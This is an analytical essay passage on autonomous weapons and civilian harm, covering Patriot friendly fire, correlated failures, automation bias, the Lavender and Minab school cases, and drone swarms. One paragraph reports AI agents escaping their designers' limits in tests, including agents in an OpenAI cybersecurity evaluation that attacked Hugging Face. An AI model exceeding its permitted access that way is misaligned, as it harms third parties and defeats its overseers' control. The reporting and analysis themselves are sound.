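The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, cautioned that there was often too little data to establish the exact causes. Alongside the two losses, it reported that Patriots engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and almost certainly stopped them all. None of the missiles did any damage. Any judgement of how automation affected the death toll in this war has to include the people those missiles might have killed.

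Coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights during the campaign, and Patriots shot down two of these aircraft, or roughly one per 20,000 flights. But Patriots made only eleven engagements in all, so 18 percent of their engagements destroyed friendly aircraft. Friendly flights outnumbered enemy missiles by more than 4,000 to one, so even very rare mistakes about friendly aircraft made up a large share of the engagements. An engineer could therefore judge the system very safe from its error rate per flight, even though a pilot who knew the share of engagements that hit friendly aircraft might refuse to fly near it.

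People made a similar mistake in the same war without wrong information from a Patriot computer. In a third incident, an American pilot mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy one and fired on it, though nobody died.

### Normal accidents

These events fit well with a theory that the sociologist Charles Perrow set out in *Normal Accidents*. He argued that some technologies will have serious accidents however hard people try to prevent them. These technologies are complex, so small faults combine in ways nobody foresaw, and tightly coupled, so one failure leads to the next before anyone can intervene. His main example was the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station. Someone had left a valve closed in the emergency cooling system, and a repair tag on another part of the control panel hid the light that would have shown it. The operators took eight minutes to discover the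 closed valve and more than two hours to find another that had stuck open.

The Tornado accident was complex in the same way. Nobody planning the shipment of radio equipment would have expected a delay to matter to a British pilot whose IFF had failed. Both accidents were also tightly coupled. The first crew had a minute to decide, and the second had practically no time between getting ready and firing. The standby order, meant to give people a second look, led to the misunderstanding that killed White. Sagan found the same pattern in the case of the bomber that crashed near the Thule radar station it was watching.

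Perrow's theory can sound too fatalistic. Hawley also calls the shootdowns normal accidents, but he had warned the Army in a 1992 paper about the dangers of relying on automation in air defence. After the war, an investigator told him that he had predicted everything that happened. The Defense Science Board was puzzled that nobody had fixed the encrypted IFF, which had performed poorly in many training exercises. An accident that follows eleven years of ignored warnings is partly a failure of management. Hawley cites air traffic controllers and nuclear submarine crews as people who also work with complex systems but have kept accidents very rare.

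Perrow could reply that the Army might have repaired the IFF and then suffered a different accident. Hawley's experience gives this some support. He says researchers can predict quite well what kinds of error an automated system will produce, but not how many or when. Scharre draws a more practical point from Perrow: designers may be unable to estimate the chance of a failure in advance, which is a serious problem for a commander who has to decide whether that chance is low enough.

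### One flaw in 500 weapons

The two shootdowns killed only three people, partly because each involved one missile hitting one aircraft. Scharre is more worried that a fault in one weapon will probably be present in every other weapon of the same type.

Suppose an army sends out 500 autonomous weapons, each of which has a 2 percent chance of attacking the wrong target. If the errors are independent, the expected number of wrong attacks is 500 × 0.02 = 10. The standard deviation, which measures how far the result typically is from the average, is √(500 × 0.02 × 0.98), or about 3. There would usually be between 7 and 13 wrong attacks, and the chance of 20 or more would be about 0.3 percent.

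Suppose instead that the weapons share one flaw, and that on any given day there is a 2 percent chance of conditions that trigger it in all 500. The average is still 10 wrong attacks a day, because 0.02 × 500 = 10, but the standard deviation rises to 500 × √(0.02 × 0.98), or 70. On average, 98 days out of every 100 have no wrong attacks, and the other two have 500 each.

Real weapons would fall in between. If *n* weapons each have a chance *p* of error, and the errors of any two have correlation *ρ*, the standard deviation of the number of errors is √(*np*(1 − *p*)(1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)). A correlation of only 0.1 raises it from 3 to about 22.

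The correlation matters even though the average number of wrong attacks is the same in each case, partly because the shared flaw is so hard to notice. The army would see independent errors on the first day, but with the shared flaw it has an even chance of seeing none for 34 days, by which time the generals may have ordered thousands more weapons. The harm may also grow faster than the number of errors. An army can investigate ten mistaken attacks and compensate the families, but 500 in an afternoon could destroy its own front line or provoke a neighbouring state.

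In war, the 2 percent may not be a matter of chance either, because an enemy who finds a flaw can choose when to trigger it. Scharre points out that an enemy will look for such flaws and try to exploit them, by feeding the sensors false signals or by learning what the weapons predictably do.

Scharre thinks thousands of soldiers are very unlikely to make exactly the same mistake at once. He is generally right, but he overlooks how alike training can make them. The Army had taught all its Patriot crews to trust the system, so their errors were not independent. Software flaws are also easier to correct, because once engineers understand one, they can fix it in every weapon with one update, whereas an army has to retrain its crews one by one.

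### Asking a person to approve

After the war, the Defense Science Board recommended giving Patriot operators more control. That alone may not prevent mistakes like the shot at the Tornado, which an operator had approved.

Human approval worked much better in the Soviet Union on 26 September 1983, in a case Scharre also describes. A new warning system reported that the United States had launched five nuclear missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, thought it made no sense to start a nuclear war with only five, so he reported a malfunction. The satellites had in fact registered sunlight on clouds as launches. Petrov knew something that the computer did not take into account, while the Patriot crew, with no working link to the wider air picture, had little information except what the computer gave them.

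Even a well-informed operator can lose the habit of checking. A general who asked for help after the shootdowns described the job to Hawley's laboratory as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley says people are very bad at watching a machine that is nearly always right. Operators' skills can also fade. According to Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), an Army briefing found that officers who had trained for 12 years mainly against ballistic missiles had lost some of their ability to track everything else in the air. Hawley concludes that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automated.

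Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), tested 9,000 adults in nine countries for automation bias. The participants had to identify aircraft with advice from either an AI system or a human analyst. People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and the effect levelled off among those who knew most. So a short course on a new targeting system could make its operators trust it more than they should. But the participants were members of the public, and nobody would die if they were wrong. An officer in a war might be more careful, or more tired and hurried.

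The most disputed case comes from Gaza. In *'Lavender'* (2024), published by the magazine +972, Yuval Abraham reported what six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers told him about a system of that name. They said it scored people in Gaza on how likely they were to be militants and at one point marked as many as 37,000. They also said the army knew it was wrong in about 10 percent of cases. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each name, mostly checking that the target was male.

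If these figures are right, one officer could approve the whole list in just over 200 hours. About 3,700 of the names would be wrong if the error rate held throughout, and the check would catch very few of them, because a wrongly listed man would pass it. Repeating the check would not help, because an approval step removes errors only if the person looks at something that could reveal them.

The Israeli military rejected this account. In a statement published by The Guardian, it said it did not use an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone was one. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and said analysts must independently verify that each target is lawful. Outsiders have no complete records of how long the officers took or how often they rejected a name, so they must rely on anonymous witnesses and the military's own statements.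 In both accounts, people ordered the strikes and used the system to support their decisions.

People also misidentify targets without any such list. In May 2023, American forces killed a civilian, Lutfi Hasan Masto, instead of an al-Qaeda leader, according to CENTCOM, the US military command for the Middle East.

### Conditions the software has not met

The Patriot followed written rules that an investigator could read afterwards. Newer target-recognition software learns from examples, and its mistakes can be harder to foresee. Scharre cites a 2015 experiment in which image-recognition networks identified patterns as animals and other objects with more than 99.6 percent confidence, although people saw only what looked like static or wavy lines. No human lookout would make that mistake, so a commander's experience with human lookouts does little to help predict it.

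The US Air Force had a similar surprise with experimental targeting software, Patrick Tucker reported for Defense One in 2021. The software had learned to find a single missile seen from an oblique angle. When the Air Force gave it images of several missiles from almost directly overhead, it was right about 25 percent of the time, although it estimated its accuracy at 90 percent. An operator who relied on that estimate to decide when to check its results would have checked far too rarely.

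Language models have shown a different weakness, inconsistency. In *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations*, Aryan Shrivastava, Jessica Hullman and Max Lamparth (2024) repeatedly gave five models the same simulated crisis. The recommended actions often differed substantially between runs, and changes in wording that kept the same meaning could also change the advice. Developers have replaced the models in all these tests with much better ones, so the error rates are out of date. It is still hard to know in advance which conditions will be unfamiliar, because an enemy will try to create them.

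Gisel of the Red Cross told AFP in November 2026 that AI agents had already escaped their designers' limits in test environments. He may have been thinking of an incident that July, when agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation attacked the company Hugging Face. OpenAI acknowledged the attack in its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

### Testing, limits and the open sea

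Militaries have their own reasons to prevent these failures. The Arms Control Association's *Stopping ‘Killer Robots’*, which argues for a ban, acknowledges that the danger of friendly fire at machine speed encourages militaries to keep people involved. Militaries can also test their weapons, limit where and how long the weapons operate, and make them switch themselves off.

Testing finds many faults, but rare ones are hard to catch. To be 95 percent confident that a weapon makes fewer than one mistake in 20,000 encounters, roughly the Patriot's rate with friendly flights, engineers would need about 60,000 test encounters without a mistake. The tests would also have to resemble the war in which the weapon is used. When eight American F-22 fighters first crossed the international date line, all their onboard computers failed because nobody had tested for the crossing. An army also has to act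 on its test results. Hawley reports that incidents like those of 2003 still occur when tests of newer Patriot software depart from the script.

Limits on area and time are more dependable, because they work even when nobody has foreseen the fault. If civilians pass through a region at a steady rate, a weapon that covers a quarter of the area for a tenth of the time will encounter about a fortieth as many civilians. The weapon will also find fewer enemies, which is a drawback for armies that choose a Harpy over a HARM because they don't know where the radar is.

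Self-deactivation is a time limit built into the weapon. A mine that goes dead after a month would not have hurt a Syrian family who came home a year later. The mechanism needs to be reliable, since a 1 percent failure rate would leave 100 live mines in a field of 10,000. During that month, the mine is still as indiscriminate as any other.

The best evidence that autonomy can be safe comes from warships, which have carried automatic missile defences for decades with few accidents. In one, during the 1991 Gulf War, an American frigate's automatic gun locked on to decoy foil released by the battleship Missouri, and four of its rounds hit the Missouri, though nobody was hurt. Because crews have so little time to react to a missile, requiring a person to approve each shot would probably have led to more deaths than it prevented. Even Hawley, who criticises the Patriot, thinks that a high level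 of automation is clearly necessary against a large salvo of ballistic missiles.

The Patriot's history suggests how far this record applies elsewhere. Its automatic mode came from Safeguard, an American system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where almost nothing else would be flying. Hawley thinks this degree of automation suited Safeguard. The Army then used similar logic in the lower sky, where the Patriot had to tell a few missiles from thousands of friendly aircraft. The open sea is also relatively empty, but land battles are more crowded, like the sky over Kuwait, and they are where radio jamming gives armies the strongest reason to let drones choose their own targets.

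## Whether machines could harm fewer civilians than soldiers do

Soldiers also kill the wrong people in crowded places. They may be frightened, exhausted or angry, or may misread what they see. So "people kill people" can be used to argue for autonomous weapons. If people are the problem, civilians might be safer when a machine chooses the targets.

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, made this argument most fully in *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009). He expected robots to behave better than soldiers in war, though not perfectly. A robot has no need to defend itself, so it can hold fire when the situation is unclear. It has no fear, anger or desire for revenge. It could carry sensors that people lack and combine information from many sources faster than they can. It would also record its own actions and those of the soldiers beside it.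 Arkin proposed an "ethical governor", software that would block any attack that violated the laws of war or the unit's orders.

Anyone who accepts this argument has to give up the causal claim. Arkin agrees that people kill people, often wrongly, so he expects the number of civilians killed to depend on whether soldiers or machines do the shooting.

### Waiting to be sure

The advantage of not needing self-defence is clearest at a checkpoint. Suppose a car is coming too fast towards a soldier. Let *p* be the chance that the driver is a bomber, *h* the harm if the soldier wrongly holds fire, and *c* the harm if he shoots an innocent family. Shooting looks better to him when *p* × *h* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *c*, or when *p* is above *c*/(*c* + *h*). If he counts the two harms as equal, he shoots when *p* is above 50 percent. If a robot stands there alone instead, and its owners value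 it at a hundredth of the family's lives, it should fire only when *p* is above about 99 percent.

The advantage shrinks if the robot guards a barracks full of soldiers, because then *h* again includes human lives. The army also chooses the number, and a commander with few robots and many checkpoints might tell them to shoot much sooner.

A remotely piloted machine brings most of the same benefit, since its operator is not in danger either. It can also carry the better sensors and keep the record. Much of what Arkin credits to robots therefore comes from taking the soldier out of the vehicle. Autonomy is needed only to remove human anger and misperception from the decision to fire.

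### What soldiers told the Army

For evidence about anger, Arkin drew on a 2006 US Army mental-health survey of 1,320 soldiers and 447 marines in Iraq. About one in ten said they had unnecessarily hit or kicked a civilian or damaged civilian property. Seventeen percent thought troops should treat all non-combatants as insurgents. Only 55 percent of the soldiers and 40 percent of the marines said they would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent person. Respondents with high levels of anger were about twice as likely to have mistreated civilians as those with low levels.

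These answers are alarming, and the true figures may be worse, since some people won't admit to such things even anonymously. But the survey asked about hitting people and damaging property, not killing. It can't show how many civilian deaths came from rage rather than from honest mistakes or attacks in which commanders expected some civilians to die. A machine that doesn't feel rage would help prevent deaths caused by rage, but might not prevent the others.

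### The crew that misread its own screens

Arkin's example of misperception is Iran Air Flight 655. On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser Vincennes, while fighting Iranian gunboats, shot down the airliner over the Persian Gulf and killed all 290 people on board. The ship's combat system had correctly recorded that the aircraft was climbing and sending a civilian transponder code. But men in the control room reported that it was descending towards them, and one reported a military code. The missile hit about seven minutes after the airliner took off.

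The Navy's investigators concluded that stress and the expectation of an attack had led the crew to unconsciously distort the data to fit what they already believed. They called this "scenario fulfillment". A program that read the altitude and was set not to fire at a climbing aircraft with a civilian code would not have shot down the airliner.

The computer on the Vincennes had better information than the crew using it. The ship's large screens did not show whether an aircraft was climbing, so the crew had to work it out from successive readings on a smaller one. A better display might have saved the airliner while leaving the decision with the captain. The captain of a nearby frigate, the Sides, followed the same aircraft and judged that it was no threat. The Patriot crew that shot down the British Tornado in 2003 had the reverse problem, because they believed a computer that was wrong.

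### Two official and academic cases for the machines

The United States took up the humanitarian argument in March 2018, in a working paper for the CCW talks. The paper listed five ways in which emerging technologies in autonomous weapons could protect civilians. Munitions could destroy or deactivate themselves. Commanders could learn more about where civilians are, and could better predict the effects of an attack. Weapons could strike more accurately by identifying, selecting and engaging targets automatically. Troops with unmanned systems in front of them would less often need to fire immediately in self-defence.

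Of the measures the paper discusses, only automatic target selection requires an autonomous weapon. Better maps of where civilians are and better predictions help people make decisions, and a self-destruct timer stops a weapon from acting. A government could adopt all three and still forbid weapons that choose their own targets, so the paper makes a stronger case for military software in general than for autonomy.

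In *Autonomous Killer Robots Are Probably Good News*, the philosopher Müller (2016) goes further and argues against a ban. He expects robots to commit fewer war crimes because they do not rape, do not get angry or afraid, and follow orders more closely. He also expects fewer deaths among both soldiers and civilians. He answers the charge that robots could not obey international humanitarian law by arguing that a commander can do much of the legal assessment in advance. For example, if a commander has good reason to think that only enemy warships are in a stretch of ocean, a drone may attack any ship it finds there.

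Müller makes large concessions. He expects robots to make errors because they lack common sense. He thought it feasible to build a weapon that recognises a tank or a submarine, but thought one that can tell a fighter from a civilian would be very difficult to build for some time. He accepts that robots could make war more likely in the short run, and his favourable verdict depends on that effect being small. He also says the consequences "would certainly be bad" if the weapons became cheap and easy to obtain, and the ICRC now warns that they can be both.

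Robots that follow orders more closely than soldiers do are still only as humane as their orders. Müller says that they will not intentionally commit war crimes "unless programmed to do so", so their conduct depends a good deal on the people who program them.

### Could be better, are better, would be better

Someone who says machines will spare civilians may mean that engineers could build such machines, that they already have, or that armies would use them in ways that spare civilians.

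Engineers could probably build machines that harm fewer civilians than soldiers do, at least for narrow tasks. Expecting an attack can make a person forget an altitude, but it doesn't affect a computer's record of it, and warships already rely on automatic defences against missiles. The evidence that today's machines already do better than soldiers among civilians is much weaker. No army seems to have published a test showing that a weapon distinguishes civilians from fighters in battle better than soldiers can. Arkin himself has supported a moratorium until such weapons meet his standard. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, whose tools the Pentagon used in its operations against Iran, has argued that the technology is not yet reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, according to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV.

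Even excellent machines would not protect civilians if armies used them for other purposes. Suppose software cuts the time needed to prepare a target from three hours to ten minutes, and the staff have 3,000 hours before a war begins. They used to prepare 1,000 targets in that time. They could now prepare the same 1,000 in about 167 hours and spend nearly three more hours checking each one, or they could use the same software to prepare 18,000 targets without checking any of them further.

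The Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026 and, according to Bloomberg, which reviewed it, expects AI to "increase the tempo of operations". The Pentagon also added material on reducing civilian harm and suggested that AI could compare data from several sources to check whether a target is what it seems. Officers with a deadline may still have to choose between acting quickly and taking care to avoid harming civilians.

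### Fewer deaths per strike and more deaths

A simple example shows why the choice matters. An air force makes 100 strikes and kills an average of 0.4 civilians in each, so 40 civilians die. It then acquires a system that halves the harm to 0.2 per strike. Because the strikes are now quicker to prepare and easier to defend in public, it makes 300 of them:

**before: 100 × 0.4 = 40 deaths**

**after: 300 × 0.2 = 60 deaths**

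Its spokesman can truthfully say that each strike now kills half as many civilians on average, although total civilian deaths have risen by 50 percent. Total deaths would have stayed the same at 200 strikes. In general, if deaths per strike fall to a fraction *f* of their old level, total deaths rise once the number of strikes is more than 1/*f* times the old number.

A defender of the new system could answer that the extra 200 strikes may have replaced something worse. If infantry and artillery would otherwise have gone into a town and killed 30 civilians, the right comparison is 70 deaths with the old system against 60 with the new one. The strikes might also have shortened the war. Both points are fair, so neither the death rate per strike nor the total from strikes is enough to judge the system. One has to count the civilians who die in the whole campaign and estimate how many would have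 died without the system.

Steven Feldstein, a former American official now at the Carnegie Endowment, doubts that armies use AI targeting systems mainly to spare civilians. In *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), he says armies use them primarily to generate as many valuable targets as possible. American and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war against Iran, and 13,000 within a month. The software helped, but these figures don't show how many strikes there would have been without it. There might still have been many, because Donald Trump had ordered an overwhelming assault and a government can bomb heavily with older methods.

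### Have high-technology wars spared civilians?

In its *UN Security Council* statement of September 2025, the ICRC used history to answer the humanitarian case. It said that promoters of new weapons have always called them more humane, presenting chemical weapons as more benign than artillery in the First World War and blinding lasers as less lethal than bullets in the 1980s. The ICRC said it had seen "the most widespread and indiscriminate devastation" in today's most technologically sophisticated conflicts, rather than better outcomes for civilians.

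This is good evidence against the idea that advanced technology by itself protects civilians, but weak evidence that the technology caused the devastation. The ICRC did not name the wars or compare them with similar wars fought with simpler weapons. A war may be terrible for civilians because it takes place in a dense city, or because a government accepts more civilian deaths for each target than it used to. Russian forces ruined much of Grozny in 1999 and 2000 mainly with unguided shells, rockets and bombs.

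Policy can change how many civilians die even when the weapons stay the same. In Afghanistan, American and NATO commanders tightened their rules on air strikes in 2008 and 2009. The United Nations mission there counted 828 civilians killed by forces on the government's side in 2008 and 596 in 2009, a fall of 28 percent, even though the war was growing more violent. The tighter rules may not explain the whole fall, but a new weapon is unlikely to explain it.

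So the ICRC's comparison does not separate the effects of technology from those of policy. This is a serious fault when judging whether a machine could be more careful than a soldier, but it matters less when judging whether armies will use machines carefully, since that depends partly on their policies. Arkin could fairly say that nobody has tried his robots, and the ICRC could fairly reply that governments have a poor record of keeping similar promises about earlier weapons.

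### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Airwars (2026), a group that documents civilian deaths, has identified at least 157 of the dead by name, including 123 children, none older than 13. Early Iranian reports put the death toll at 168, and a local prosecutor later reduced the official figure to 156.

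There is strong evidence that American missiles hit the school in Minab. Analysts identified fragments at the site as parts of a Tomahawk, which Iran does not have, according to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*. The New York Times (2026) reported in March that a preliminary military inquiry had found the United States responsible. Officers had set the coordinates using outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency. The US government has not publicly accepted responsibility, and Trump at first suggested that Iran had done it. A UN-backed mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*, but the mission's report is not binding.

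The school stood on land that had once been part of a base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. It was walled off by 2017, and a satellite image from 2018 shows a football pitch and brightly painted walls. American analysts noticed the changes in 2019, but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database, which still listed the site as military. These details come from a Bloomberg investigation that relied on more than two dozen unnamed current and former officials. NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School* summarizes it at length.

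Whether AI played a part is much less certain. People familiar with the operation told Semafor in March that human intelligence failures were to blame, not AI, according to Newser's *Human Error, Not AI, Blamed in Iran School Strike* (2026). Bloomberg's sources said in September that over-reliance on AI had contributed. The school had been entered into the Maven Smart System, a targeting platform made by Palantir, and was among the targets the system recommended for the first day. Some officers had expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. NDTV's headline puts AI "behind" the strike, which is a stronger claim than Bloomberg's wording supports.

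The two accounts may both be true. AI did not build the wall or fail to update the database, but officers may have checked less because they trusted it to check for them. *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (Opinio Juris, 2026) takes roughly this view, that AI can amplify existing failures. To show that AI made the difference, investigators would have to establish that officers without Maven would have looked at the site again, which they might not have done. In *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, Crootof (2026) recalls that American strikes killed at least 42 people at a medical facility in Afghanistan in 2015 and ten civilians, seven of them children, in 2021.

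The Tomahawk used at Minab was not an autonomous weapon. It flies to a place that people have chosen, and by every account people approved this strike. No one claims that they acted from fear or revenge, so a calmer decision-maker would not have helped, though a more suspicious one might have. After the strike, Palantir added a feature to Maven that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and looks for reasons to reject it. Zee News, citing Bloomberg, reports that this has already caught some anomalies.

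That is the best evidence for Arkin's side, because it suggests that software can find mistakes people miss. But the military went to war without it. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth had also cut the Pentagon's staff for reducing civilian harm by about 90 percent, and the team at Central Command, which ran the attack, had gone from ten people to one. No civilian-harm specialist reviewed the school. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) says three sources told CNN that the Pentagon's target-development platform carried warnings to recheck old intelligence, and that officials ignored them for "expediency".

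The strike shows that an army can have software capable of protecting civilians and still leave that protection out, or ignore it, when its leaders want speed. One strike is not enough evidence to tell how armies in general will use such systems.

### The missing field data

To find out whether autonomy spares civilians, researchers would need a record of every strike in a campaign, including the kind of target, how many people were nearby, which weapon the army used and how thoroughly a person checked it before the strike. They would also need independent counts of the dead and a list of the attacks the army considered but called off. They could usefully compare similar units of one army that followed the same rules but received a new system at different times. If civilian deaths fell in each unit soon after the system arrived, and the number of strikes did not rise enough to cancel the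 gain, Arkin's case would be much stronger.

The comparison would need many strikes, because civilian deaths are concentrated in a few of them. Suppose the old weapon kills 20 civilians in one strike out of 50 and nobody in the rest, an average of 0.4 per strike. The new one kills 20 in one strike out of 100, an average of 0.2. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5 percent significance level, researchers would need about 2,300 strikes with each weapon. A disaster like Minab would distort even a comparison that large, because its 157 dead equal the number expected from 785 strikes at 0.2 deaths per strike.

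Armies have at least some such records but keep them secret. Publishing how a weapon chose its targets could help an enemy deceive it, and publishing its mistakes could lead to prosecutions or lost votes. Outside groups can count bodies and examine craters, but they usually cannot tell which software proposed a target or how long anyone looked at it. They may not even be able to tell whose weapon it was. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, denied that American munitions were connected to 38 other damaged schools and health facilities in Iran, according to Airwars.

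Arkin and Müller both expect the machines' own records to help. Müller says police officers commit far fewer crimes when they have to film themselves, but the evidence for this has weakened since he wrote. A randomised trial with more than 2,000 officers in Washington, DC, reported in 2017, found that body cameras had no detectable effect on the use of force. Recordings also do little for the public if the army withholds them.

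The Minab inquiry began in March, and officials told Bloomberg that it had been nearly complete for months. In October, The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported that Hegseth's advisers planned to withhold the report until after the elections at the earliest. In late November, the Pentagon had still given no cause for the strike, according to a Russian summary of an article in The Atlantic. A House bill would require the Pentagon to send the final report to the Armed Services Committee within 30 days of completion, but the Pentagon said in October that the investigation was still under way.

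## How many people an attack needs: mass, access and refusal

American and Israeli forces needed many thousands of people to strike 1,000 targets in Iran in a day, even with software to help them. People who argue that "people kill people" take this effort for granted. Anyone who wanted to kill on a large scale has usually had to recruit, pay and feed many helpers, and persuade them to go through with it. If machines replace most of the helpers, a leader can order a larger attack, a smaller group can carry one out, and fewer people can refuse.

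### A million rifles and a million drones

The computer scientist Stuart Russell argued in *Robots in war* (2016) that the main strategic danger of autonomous weapons is that a few people could use them to launch a very large attack. A million Kalashnikov rifles can kill an enormous number of people only if a million soldiers carry them, and an army that size needs something like a whole country to support it. A few people could buy and program a million autonomous weapons, so Russell thinks they would be weapons of mass destruction. In *Stuart Russell and Zachary Kallenborn on Drone Swarms* (2021), a podcast from the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on risks from AI, he compared the weapons to Google, which answers billions of queries a day by adding computers instead of staff.

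Russell's argument is about engagements per decision in the identity for counting deaths. In an invented example, a commander wants to make 10,000 attacks in a day. He needs 1,000 trained pilots if each can make ten attacks, but only ten people if each can launch 1,000 drones that find their own targets.

Someone must still build such weapons, charge them and move them within range, so Russell exaggerates when he says they need no support staff. But factory workers and lorry drivers may not know that they are helping with an attack. A worker who assembles quadcopters for photographers can't refuse to take part in a massacre that somebody plans a year later. Nuclear weapons already let a small crew destroy a city, but very few states can make them, whereas small drones use parts that are on general sale.

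An article published by the World Economic Forum (2022) suggested that special-purpose chips could shrink autonomous weapons to a few centimetres across, and that a million of them would fit in a shipping container. A 40-foot container holds about 67 cubic metres, enough for a million four-centimetre cubes. But a drone that small can carry only a tiny charge and won't fly far. The drones that cause most of the deaths in Ukraine are much larger. If each one takes up a twentieth of a cubic metre when packed, the same container holds about 1,300.

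### When a swarm counts as a weapon of mass destruction

Zachary Kallenborn, an analyst of unmanned weapons, made a related argument in a study for the US Air Force, *Are Drone Swarms Weapons of Mass Destruction?* (2020). He uses "swarm" only for drones that communicate with and adjust to one another without human help. If people coordinate the drones, or program their movements in advance, he calls them "drones en masse".

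Kallenborn thinks very large swarms will have to choose their own targets, because nobody could follow 50 drones through a battle, let alone 10,000. A security guard can watch 50 video feeds because almost nothing happens in them. Hiring more operators would cancel the savings. In 2020, he also thought that software could not reliably tell a rifle from a rake, or a soldier from a farmer who owns a rifle. A large armed swarm that picks its own targets would therefore resemble a chemical weapon, because it could kill huge numbers of people and its user could not confine the harm to soldiers. The comparison would not apply to smaller swarms or to swarms whose targets people choose.

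If these swarms were labelled weapons of mass destruction, the Outer Space Treaty and the Seabed Treaty would apply to them, because both ban certain placements of such weapons without defining the term. Writing for the Modern War Institute, Kallenborn also suggested that governments should debate whether a 10,000-drone attack on civilians would justify military intervention.

Kallenborn points out that a swarm of 10,000 drones with large bombs would pass any threshold for mass casualties. So would 10,000 crewed bombers, but nobody calls a bomber a weapon of mass destruction for that reason. His argument therefore depends on Russell's point that a swarm takes far fewer people to operate. Kallenborn worries that swarms will be unable to distinguish between people, while Russell worries that someone could use them to wipe out a particular ethnic group. Better recognition software would weaken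 Kallenborn's case for calling swarms weapons of mass destruction, but it would make the massacre Russell fears easier to carry out.

Kallenborn acknowledges that swarms kill by ordinary means, such as bullets and explosives, and that they would deter an enemy less reliably than nuclear weapons because defences can stop them. In a later chapter, *Swarming Drones*, he writes that in May 2021 Israel became the first state to use a swarm in combat. He adds that swarms depend on a strong industrial base and are vulnerable to an enemy who interferes with their information. One drone's mistake can also spread to all the others.

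### "Slaughterbots" and Scharre's reply

In November 2017 Russell and the Future of Life Institute released "Slaughterbots", a short film timed for a meeting of the CCW. In it, palm-sized drones recognise people's faces, fly up to their heads and set off a small explosive charge. A salesman boasts that $25 million worth of them could kill half a city, and unknown attackers then use them to murder politicians and activists. Russell told Crowder (2017), in a *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* interview, that within a few months he could probably build a single quadcopter that would find a person by their face and give them a rose. He guessed that a wartime crash programme could mass-produce a weapon in less than two years.

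Scharre answered the film in *Why You Shouldn't Fear 'Slaughterbots'* (2017). He accepted that the technology existed, but he thought the story relied on four assumptions that ranged from questionable to "completely fanciful" (quoted in Mind Matters' *Slaughterbots*, 2018): governments would mass-produce tiny drones as weapons of mass destruction, nobody would have an effective defence, governments would fail to keep military-grade weapons from terrorists, and terrorists would be able to coordinate huge attacks.

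The war in Ukraine has shown that both the film and Scharre overstated their claims about defences. Scharre wrote that something as simple as chicken wire could defeat the film's drones, and both armies now hang nets over roads and trenches. They also jam radio links and send up interceptor drones. Ukraine's General Staff says its forces shot down nearly 60 percent of Russia's jet-powered Geran-4 drones over three months, and up to 80 percent in some attacks (UA.News, *Ukraine's Air Defense Forces Shoot Down 60–80% of Russian Jet Drones*). *Ukraine's jet-drone kill rate just hit 55%* (Zoria, 2026) gives a slightly lower figure. Yet small drones still cause most battlefield casualties, according to the Kyiv Independent's *How Ukraine gained the upper hand in the drone war against Russia* (2026).

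An attacker can make up for the drones a defence stops by sending more. To get 40 through, the attacker must send 100 if the defence stops 60 percent, and 200 if it stops 80 percent. Such a defence saves many lives and makes the attack more expensive, but it works best when the attacker can't afford the extra drones.

Scharre doubted that governments would mass-produce tiny drones to massacre civilians. Governments now make small armed drones by the million each year, according to Military Times' *Ukraine says more than 80% of enemy targets now destroyed by drones* (2026). Zelenskyy says, citing internal Russian documents, that Russia plans to spend $12 billion on jet drones and loitering munitions in 2027. Ukraine and Russia use most of their drones against soldiers and equipment, so this production doesn't prove Scharre wrong. But the factories he found hard to imagine now exist, and a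 government could use their drones against civilians.

Drones also have a very large effect on the battlefield. Ukraine recorded 819,737 drone hits on video in 2025, nearly 240,000 of them on enemy personnel, or about 650 a day. Ukrainian units have a reason to report as many hits as they can, because hits earn them points to spend on equipment. The video requirement limits exaggeration, but a hit doesn't always kill, and several drones may hit the same person. In the film, a handful of unknown people cause the slaughter, whereas Ukraine needed an army to make these attacks. Its record therefore supports the fear that drones can kill on a huge scale, but not yet the fear that a few people can do it alone.

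### How many pilots Ukraine needs

Most small attack drones in Ukraine still need their own pilot. *Moving Targets*, a West Point article on drone terrorism, opens with a June 2025 attack in which Ukrainian agents parked lorries near Russian airbases and released drones from under false roofs, damaging or destroying many aircraft. Zelenskyy said that the attack used 117 drones and a corresponding number of operators.

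Remote control alone can greatly reduce the number of people an attack needs. Ukraine's dedicated drone forces make up 2.5 percent of its military personnel but account for 35 percent of hits on enemy targets, according to a claim reported by Radio Svoboda. That is about 21 times as many hits per person as in the rest of the armed forces. The comparison overstates the drone forces' advantage, because the rest includes cooks, medics and mechanics. Pilots chose every target, so autonomy can't explain most of the difference.

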